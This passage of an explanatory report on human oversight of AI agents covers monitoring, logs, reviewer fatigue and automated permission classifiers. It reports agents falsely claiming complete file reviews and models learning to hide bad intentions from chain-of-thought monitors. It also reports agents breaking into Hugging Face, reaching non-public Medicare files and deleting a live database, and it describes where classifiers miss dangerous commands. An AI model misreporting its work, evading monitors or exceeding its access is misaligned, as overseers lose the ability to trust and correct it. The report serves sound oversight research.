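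A well-chosen signal can reveal some faults much earlier. In another of the laboratory's tasks, an agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg off the ground). Ryo, the lead researcher, first looks at a plot of the left and right legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they rise together, he can see at a glance that something has already gone wrong.

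The same plot can hide a subtler fault. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them may shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error, and the plot still looks plausible. An overseer would find the shift by comparing a few labels with the original video, which the agent's processing did not change.

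The team did not watch its agents continuously, although Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of real-time monitoring. The plot is stronger evidence that a quick visual check can work than that a person could keep up with a live run.

Before the run, the team debated how much of the scientific method to put in the instructions. A minimal prompt contained only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. With the minimal prompt, the agent had to make more assumptions, which showed the team where it went wrong. The maximal prompt prevented foreseeable mistakes, but Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that it could "smuggle a solution" into the task and make the agent look more capable than it was.

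In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, while the maximal prompt cost more to run. Detailed instructions also require someone to anticipate the fault. The team could have told the agent to calculate an average for each fly first, but only if they had realized it might do something else.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Many users read only the agent's final message, not the trace. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, checked such messages against records of what the agents had done. They gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs, and asked them to describe the scope of their review. The files were short enough for every model to process, and nothing in the instructions encouraged cheating.

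In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file, even under a lenient test that counted a file if the agent had seen one distinctive line of it. The agent ended 52.8% of these incomplete runs by explicitly and falsely claiming full coverage. It did not mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only about one in five.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted in the files, at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. The exact percentages come from file reviews and may differ for agents that book flights or answer e-mails. Still, users should not treat the statement "I reviewed all the files" as proof.

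Ordinary users also complain that agents misrepresent their own actions. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, 10.3% of the reports involved this problem. One agent reported that its work was done, and the user learned only later that it had left one of 15 files unchanged. Because people are more likely to post about failures than successes, the 10.3% does not measure how often agents do this.

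A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. The agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is reasonable, since a summary doesn't need to list every file the agent opened. But reports were no more or less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so an overseer could not use an incomplete report as a warning sign.

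As the agent's actions diverged from its original plan, its reports also became more like the plan relative to the actions. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. A report that resembles the plan may therefore reassure them just when the work has gone off course.

We don't know how often the reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported each claim, and a human coder then checked 99 of its verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of those claims, but the coder accepted only 36. The researchers rightly drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

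### Can an overseer trust the stated reasoning?

Many models also work through a problem in writing before acting, and this chain of thought can reveal things that the final report leaves out. When Tang and colleagues tested agents without supervision, Claude 3.7 noted in its chain of thought that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked because it did not need to interact with it. An overseer who read that line could have unticked the box.

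However, the chain of thought may leave out what drove the action. GPT-4o avoided a manipulative sales page, but the only reason it gave was that it had selected the first item with a reasonable price. That explanation is no evidence that it would resist the next manipulative page. Operator did not show its reasons by default, so the researchers asked for them after the task, when it could easily have invented a plausible explanation for decisions it had already made.

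An overseer should therefore take a worrying line in the reasoning seriously, but should not be reassured if there isn't one.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for monitoring this text to work:

- The model has to write its reasoning out, and must need to do so for complex tasks.
- The text has to be in readable human language.
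- It has to match the computation that produced the action.
- The person or program monitoring it has to recognise harmful behaviour.
- Reading it has to reveal more than watching the actions alone would.

The first and third conditions are becoming harder to rely on. In 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described its newest model as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These assessments rest mainly on the companies' own tests, which outsiders cannot easily repeat.

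Monitoring an agent's reasoning is still useful where that reasoning remains informative. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said afterwards that its monitoring of their reasoning would probably have caught them if it had been switched on. Davies and Bearman warn that training can destroy this advantage. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to stop writing them down but continue the behaviour.

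An ordinary user may have even less evidence than the developer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), some providers can return the raw reasoning, while OpenAI shows only summaries. The user may therefore be reading a summary of an unreliable explanation.

### What a log can settle

A trace usually mixes text that the model wrote with records that other software made, such as the log of tool calls. The software that runs the agent's tools records each call as it happens, so the agent does not choose what is logged. As long as the agent has no permission to edit the log, the log is much better evidence than the agent's self-report for checking whether it opened a file or ran a test. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs (Article 12) and to come with instructions for the deployer (Article 13).

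Logs are long, though. The sessions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study averaged about 65 tool calls each. Only 0.3% of the calls matched a list of commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Software could show the overseer those calls first. It would need a longer list for agents that do more than write code, because other actions, such as sending an e-mail to the wrong person, are also hard to undo.

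Even an accurate log doesn't show whether the agent's actions made sense. If the log included every step of the one-fly analysis, it would still take a biologist to recognize the problem. A log may not show the effect of an action either. In the one failed pizza order, the participant believed Magentic-UI's trace, which listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained two. When the result matters, the overseer needs to check the cart, bank balance or mailbox directly.

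Some of this checking needs no judgement. Smyth and colleagues measured which files an agent had opened by comparing the list of files with the output of its tools. An agent's software could do the same and print "opened 31 of 48 files" beneath the final report. The user would then know that 17 files still needed a review, though not whether the agent had understood the 31 it opened.

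## How much time does an overseer need, and when should review happen?

An overseer with good evidence can still be too late, because the agent usually keeps working while she checks.

### The time budget

The overseer has to notice that something needs attention, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act. If these steps together take longer than the harm takes to become irreversible, she can't prevent it by watching, however careful she is.

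Suppose the benefits agent sends one of its 38 letters every ten seconds. The case worker looks at its screen every five minutes, so on average she notices a problem after two and a half minutes. She needs two minutes to see that the agent has misread seasonal wages, one minute to decide that this justifies stopping it, and half a minute to find the right button. By then six minutes have passed and the agent has sent about 36 letters.

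An immediate alarm would cut her response to three and a half minutes and save about 17 letters. If the office had also agreed in advance to stop any batch with this fault, she would not need the minute to decide and could save six more. Summer Yue lost time at the last step, when she had to run to her computer.

Understanding is harder to speed up. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who spotted a wrong answer took about four minutes on average, even though judging the answer was their only task.

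Some harms happen too fast for human review. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote that the agent deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single command to the hosting provider. He also complained that the provider required no confirmation, as TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports. The story rests on Crane's own account. If it is accurate, even someone watching the screen would have had almost no chance to react, and only a check or a block before the command could have prevented the deletion.

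### How long detection took in two incidents

In an organisation, different people often handle the four steps, and passing the problem on takes time too. Two incidents in 2026 have unusually detailed timelines that show where the time went. Both involved agents that OpenAI was running internally, so they don't show how quickly a customer's overseer would respond.

The first is the attack on Hugging Face of 11–13 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that the agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own systems, and on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, it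 found evidence that its agents were the likely attackers.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, along with cases of forbidden internet access. But the people who led the response to a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' messages meant. Another alarm in May would have been of little use unless it also reached someone who could interpret it.

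Stopping the agents took further time. Early on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used to exchange messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving this family of models, but they then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

In the second incident, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

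| Event | Date in Australia | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 19 June (18 June in the US) | – |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the e-mail | 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 4 days |

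OpenAI discovered the access in a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face attack. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government's systems had also missed it. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay before OpenAI discovered the access, but not the delay between that discovery and telling the agency.

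The delays seem to have done little damage in this case. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company's review had found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

### How many actions can one person review?

Even a quick and well-informed overseer can fall behind if she has too much to review. As an illustration, suppose an office runs 20 agents, each agent takes 30 actions an hour that need review, and each review takes 30 seconds:

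20 agents × 30 actions × 30 seconds = 18,000 seconds, or five hours of review for every hour of work.

At 30 seconds per action, the office would need five reviewers working without breaks to cover all 20 agents. One reviewer could keep up with four agents. If she tried to cover all 20 at that pace, the queue would grow by 480 actions every hour. To keep up, she would have to review each action in six seconds.

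Thirty seconds may be too little for a difficult case. If every review took four minutes, the office would need 40 hours of reviewer time every hour.

An obvious solution is to let software approve routine actions and send the reviewer only one in ten. She then has 60 actions an hour, which take up half her time. But requests don't arrive evenly, so some still have to wait. In a standard queueing model, where requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait before a review starts is

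wait = r ÷ (1 − r) × average review time,

where r is the share of the reviewer's time that reviews take up. At r = 0.5, an action waits 30 seconds on average. At r = 0.9, it waits four and a half minutes. As r approaches 1, the wait grows without limit. A manager who wants to keep the reviewer busy all day will therefore create long queues, and with them pressure to approve things quickly.

Usage data suggest that just reading an agent's output can be a heavy burden. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per instruction, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute.

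The agent often does the work in far less time than that. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. An average from one study and a median from another can't be compared exactly, but few users can read everything the agent writes as it writes it.

Expert users are best able to judge an agent's work, but they also have more of it to read. In sessions where the user appeared to be an expert at the task, the agent wrote about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices.

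### Oversight saturation

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act too fast and at too great a scale for their overseers to keep up. Reviewers may respond by trusting the agents more or by approving requests reflexively. Oversight can look normal from the outside for a long time because the approvals keep coming.

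Adding agents gives an overseer more to review. The number of actions rises in proportion to the number of agents, but the number of pairs of agents that could interact rises faster, from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. An overseer who reviews each action separately may miss a mistake that one agent makes and another relies on.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from 2025 in which four agents were organising an event together. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days. People understood the mistake early on and repeatedly told the agents that the list didn't exist, but this didn't stop them. Each agent had spent more than eight hours on the search by the time a person ended it.

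To prevent saturation, Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how many each reviewer approves per hour and how long each review takes. If the workload exceeds the cap, the organisation would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

Under this rule, the agents' speed depends on how much people can review. With one reviewer and no filtering, the office above could run only four of its 20 agents at full speed. A manager could easily avoid this slowdown by deciding that ten seconds is enough for a review, so the limit should come from measurements of how long good reviews take. Reid and colleagues propose the rule as part of an analytical framework and don't report a trial of it.

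### Four points at which to review

If people can't review everything, the organisation has to choose where to spend their time.

| Review point | What it can prevent | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Misunderstood goals, wrong assumptions and any harmful steps the plan mentions | One pause before the run | A few minutes per task |
| Before each action | Any single harmful action the reviewer recognises | A pause at every action | Grows with the number of actions |
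| During the run | The remainder of a harm that builds up gradually | None for the agent, but harm continues until the overseer reacts | Constant attention |
| After the run | Repeats of the same mistake, and lasting damage if someone can undo the action | None for the agent, but discovery may take days or weeks | Reading long records, or a sample of them |

Reviewing the plan takes little time and catches mistakes before they lead to others, but it leaves many decisions to the agent. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. According to Hackread, the PocketOS agent was working on a routine task in a test environment. A plan for that task would probably not have mentioned deleting the live database.

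A review before each action could have caught that command, but reviewing hundreds of harmless actions takes a lot of time, and people pay less attention as they see more prompts. It makes more sense to reserve this review for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents were irreversible. At that rate, the office with 20 agents would have about five irreversible actions an hour. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each and have more than half the hour left.

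This solution depends on software identifying irreversible actions before they happen. Anthropic's 0.8% figure is an estimate by its Claude model, which assessed each call separately. A series of reversible actions can also do lasting harm. For example, an agent might introduce errors into a thousand customer records one at a time, and staff might use those records for a month before anyone noticed.

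Watching an agent as it runs works best for harms that build up slowly and the overseer can recognise at a glance, but it is difficult to do well with current tools. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene in a running agent among the priorities in their international consensus on AI safety research.

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes suits work that nobody uses until someone has checked it. A programmer can let an agent write code overnight and read it in the morning, because the code doesn't affect customers until she releases it. If the agent releases the code itself, customers may have been using a faulty version for hours by the time she reads it.

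### How experienced users supervise

Many users of coding agents move from approving actions to watching the run or checking the result. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions.

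Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users supervise less often but at better-chosen moments. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The same figures could mean that people supervise less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without intervening. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks. After switching to automatic approval, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if users caught fewer mistakes overall.

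Anthropic mentions two other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. Because Claude Code required approval by default, some of the change may also just reflect people learning to adjust the settings.

The reasons for interrupting don't settle the question. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and some of those may have prevented harm. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users interrupted because they had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

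The study found a similar pattern among business customers' agents. People were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Complex tasks aren't always riskier, but the lower figure for them is a reason to doubt that people save their attention for the work that most needs it.

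The study doesn't report how many harmful actions each group of users stopped and how many they let through, so it can't show which of the two readings is right. It provides good evidence that people change how they supervise as they gain experience, but not that they get better at it.

In more recent data, people check fewer actions during the run. By August 2026 Anthropic had made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code. In this mode a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look harmful, so users no longer have to approve every command. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on the company's website, reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Cursor, a competitor, only about 7% of chats in a similar mode include any interruption.

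Vorwerck's interviews with customers include examples of both readings. One engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. Another engineer goes back to checking every action by hand when working on live infrastructure, because a mistake there could be catastrophic. This is the targeted supervision Anthropic describes. However, Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may not be typical.

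The new default also makes future usage figures harder to interpret. When users had to turn on automatic approval themselves, using it was a sign of trust. Now it may only mean that they haven't changed the settings.

### How to create more time

Organisations can also give overseers more time by slowing down the harm, most simply by adding a delay between the agent's decision and its effect. If the benefits office holds all letters until the next morning, the case worker has hours instead of six minutes to find the mistake, and she can stop all 38 letters.

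A delay only helps if somebody uses it to check the decision. It can also cause harm, for instance when an applicant urgently needs a first payment. The office could therefore delay decisions that end benefits and let decisions that start them go out immediately.

Staged release means letting the agent act on a few cases first. Suppose nine of the 38 letters are wrong, and the office sends five at random and waits for replies. There is a 76% chance that at least one of the five is wrong:

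1 − (29/38 × 28/37 × 27/36 × 26/35 × 25/34) ≈ 0.76.

If the office sends five of the 38 letters first, a recipient complains and the office finds the fault, it can hold back the other 33. This method is much less effective at catching rare mistakes. If only one of the 38 letters is wrong, there is a 13% chance that it is among the first five. The first five recipients also bear the risk for everyone else, so the office should choose cases where it can easily correct a mistake.

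An hourly spending limit caps the amount an agent can lose at the limit multiplied by the time it takes to stop the agent. With a limit of €200 an hour, an agent that runs unnoticed for ten hours can spend at most €2,000. But 20 agents with separate €200 limits can spend €40,000 in the same time, so the organisation also needs a limit for the whole group.

Reid and colleagues recommend limiting how many agents can run at once and how much computing power they use, and setting a time limit after which each agent shuts down. The time limit is useful when an agent has started others to help it, because those may keep running after someone stops the first one.

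None of these limits helps much when a single action that uses few resources can do all the harm. For example, e-mailing a patient's medical history takes almost no resources, and the recipient can read it within seconds. The overseer has to check such a message before the agent sends it, or the agent must be unable to send it.

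## Why do people approve dangerous actions, and do automated reviewers do better?

Requiring approval before an agent acts prevents harm only if the person refuses harmful requests. People often approve them even when they have the authority, evidence and time to refuse.

### Three ways to miss a mistake

Suppose the benefits agent asks the case worker to approve a letter that ends a family's payments, and the letter is wrong.

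A reviewer may approve a dangerous action because the agent is usually right. This is called automation bias, and it can affect even an alert reviewer on the first request of the day. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites an error rate of around 55% in flight-simulator studies when participants had the information to catch the automated system's mistake.

Vigilance decline is the loss of attention that comes from watching for something rare. If the case worker has been watching the agent's screen since lunch and hasn't had to step in, she may not be paying attention when the wrong letter appears. Approval fatigue comes from answering too many permission prompts. By the eightieth prompt of the day, she may click "approve" before reading it.

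Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Cutting the number of prompts reduces a reviewer's fatigue but leaves her idle for longer stretches, when her attention can drift. A break helps with both fatigue and attention, but it doesn't change how much she trusts the agent.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle prompts from coding agents. Of these, 48% said they read the prompts carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Practitioners are probably less careful than they reported, since people tend to overstate their own care.

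Even a careful reader can't always tell from an approval prompt what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files. User review contributed to 105 of the reported problems. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, like the benefits agent's "Run send_batch 0417?"

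### Loss of skill

Even an attentive overseer may no longer know the work well enough to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself causes this problem. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the more a system can do, the less its operator practises and the less they know about the current situation. Yet the operator has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. The World Economic Forum piece gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

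Mitchell and colleagues apply this to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper contains no new measurements, and the evidence it cites varies in strength. Some studies found weaker critical thinking and greater overreliance among people who use AI a lot. An early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Experienced developers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its tests.

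These findings make it plausible that supervising agents erodes skill, but they don't measure it directly. A direct measurement would compare how many harmful actions the same people catch before and after months of supervising an agent, and Mitchell and colleagues don't provide one.

Mitchell and colleagues' most worrying claim is a conjecture about a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train models on signals such as user approval, and a tired overseer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim. Training on those approvals could lead agents to produce more such summaries, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present no data showing that this has happened.

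They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but not to conclude that they won't adapt.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone doesn't show it, because most of the requested actions are probably safe.

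Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are harmful. One user refuses all ten, plus 20 harmless ones. Another refuses 30 harmless requests and none of the harmful ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but only the first stopped any harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

An approval rate is evidence of missed harm only if it exceeds the share of requests that were safe. If 50 of 1,000 requests were harmful, a user who approved 970 rejected only 30, so they approved at least 20 harmful ones.

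Approval rates can be high without fatigue. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer at OpenAI that approves 99.1% of the requests it receives.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. This suggests that people do object when an agent shows them something they can judge. But they often reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many harmful plans they catch.

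Many users let agents run commands without reviewing them. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users have also written a standing rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Without an automated reviewer, these users' commands would often run unreviewed.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

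To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic planted a known one in each session of a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

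The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 89% of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from the figures that Anthropic published:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone, for a total of 943. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so the commands that were difficult for auto mode were also harder for people.

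Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

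Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains few of the mistakes. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved the other 874. Most testers must have approved the command for some other reason, such as trust in the agent, difficulty reading the command or not caring what happened in a test environment.

### Do the results apply to real overseers?

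Anthropic had an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and published the experiment in an announcement promoting auto mode. The sample is large enough that chance can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. It is less clear whether other people would behave as the testers did.

The testers had no files of their own to lose, and nobody had trained them to oversee an agent or told them to look out for dangerous commands. Someone responsible for a live customer database may read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated and the command was clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier. An agent's real mistakes often look like a sensible next step.

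Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused in this experiment, so part of auto mode's score may come from blocking too much.

The company's data from real use point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety monitoring, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

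In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour. He notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode protects against malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

Two smaller, independent experiments found much higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers approved or denied an agent's requests with different amounts of information.

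| Experiment | What participants were doing | Harmful requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A coding job | One per session, among up to 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | Supervising the assistant | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, bare prompt | Judging requests | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt with assembled evidence | Judging requests | 6 of 12 | 76% |

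In both smaller experiments, reviewing was the participants' only job and harmful requests were common. Hossain and colleagues warn that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare.

The experiments also measured different kinds of harm. Yan counted any action beyond the task as harm, such as adding $12 of travel insurance. Of the 34 participants who approved every action individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task but which some of them may have wanted.

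The 13.6% figure describes people who are busy with something else and encounter one dangerous command among many routine ones, so it is not a fixed limit on human attention. Many users of coding agents work this way, but a trained overseer with a manageable workload might do much better.

### How an automated reviewer works

In auto mode, a language model called a classifier checks actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that harmless actions, such as reading a file, skip this check, as do ordinary edits inside the user's project. Most other actions go to the classifier first.

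The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. It has to judge what the action would do and whether the user authorised it. If a user says "clean up old branches", for instance, the classifier should block the agent from deleting branches on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

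The check has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reasons through each one before deciding. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%.

In exchange, the classifier missed more harmful actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the full check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently found that auto mode missed most overreaching actions when instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

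When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and either looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If there is no user to ask, it ends the run.

OpenAI's reviewer works similarly. According to OpenAI's documentation, an agent whose action is denied must find a safer path or stop and ask. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required a person's approval in manual mode. The automated reviewer denied seven of them, and only three led to a question for the user.

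Both systems therefore ask a person to decide only after the reviewer has blocked something. Asking the user after repeated blocks can correct false alarms, but if the reviewer wrongly allows an action, the agent carries it out without asking them.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, partly because a classifier can miss 11% of dangerous commands and a single command can delete a database. The company's earlier post concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues likewise caution that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security.

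Although the testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, the advice makes sense if the user knows that a change is important, has only a few such changes to check and would suffer the consequences of a mistake. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often people in that position catch dangerous commands. An organisation could also require approval from both the classifier and a person, but this would help only if the person were much more careful than the testers.

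In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams. Its published results cover only Claude Code, so they don't measure how well the classifier would judge actions such as e-mailing a customer.

### When asking more often lowers safety

If every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, an agent that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks selectively. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how. A program gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer. The reviewer catches every harmful action at first, but becomes less reliable once the number of requests exceeds their capacity:

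reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity), with a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0.2.

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at the 65th.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions and every twentieth one is harmful, ten in total. If the agent asks for approval every time, the reviewer is certain to catch the first harmful action, but has a 70% chance of catching the second, a 30% chance of catching the third and a 20% chance of catching each of the other seven. On average, the reviewer stops 3.4 of the ten.

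Now suppose the program sends the reviewer only 40 actions, and every fifth one is harmful. Two of the ten harmful actions go ahead without review, but the reviewer stops an average of 7.4 of the other eight, more than twice as many as when the program asks more often.

This depends on how quickly the reviewer tires and how well the program chooses which actions to send. A reviewer who never tired would stop all ten harmful actions if asked about every action. If the program sent 40 actions at random, only about two of the ten harmful ones would reach the reviewer.

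Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents. With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. These rates are high partly because Turan picked difficult cases, two-thirds of them dangerous. In everyday use, where most actions are harmless, a good program could probably send the reviewer a much smaller share.

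No people took part in the simulation. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the conclusion that asking about everything is worse follows from it. The formula also leaves out recovery, so breaks do not reduce the simulated reviewer's fatigue. The model shows that more requests can reduce safety, but only a study of real reviewers could show at what point this happens.

In Anthropic's experiment, which is only roughly comparable, the testers' catch rate also fell as prompts accumulated, but it started at about 17%, far below the model's 100%. If the reviewer in the example caught 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards, they would stop an average of 0.7 of the ten when asked about everything and 1.4 when asked about 40 actions. Asking less often would still be better, but most of the harmful actions would go through either way.

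### Comparing the remedies

Organisations can try to keep reviewers attentive in several ways, but none addresses every cause of inattention, and there is little evidence that most of them work for overseeing AI agents.

| Remedy | What it mainly addresses | Evidence from agents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
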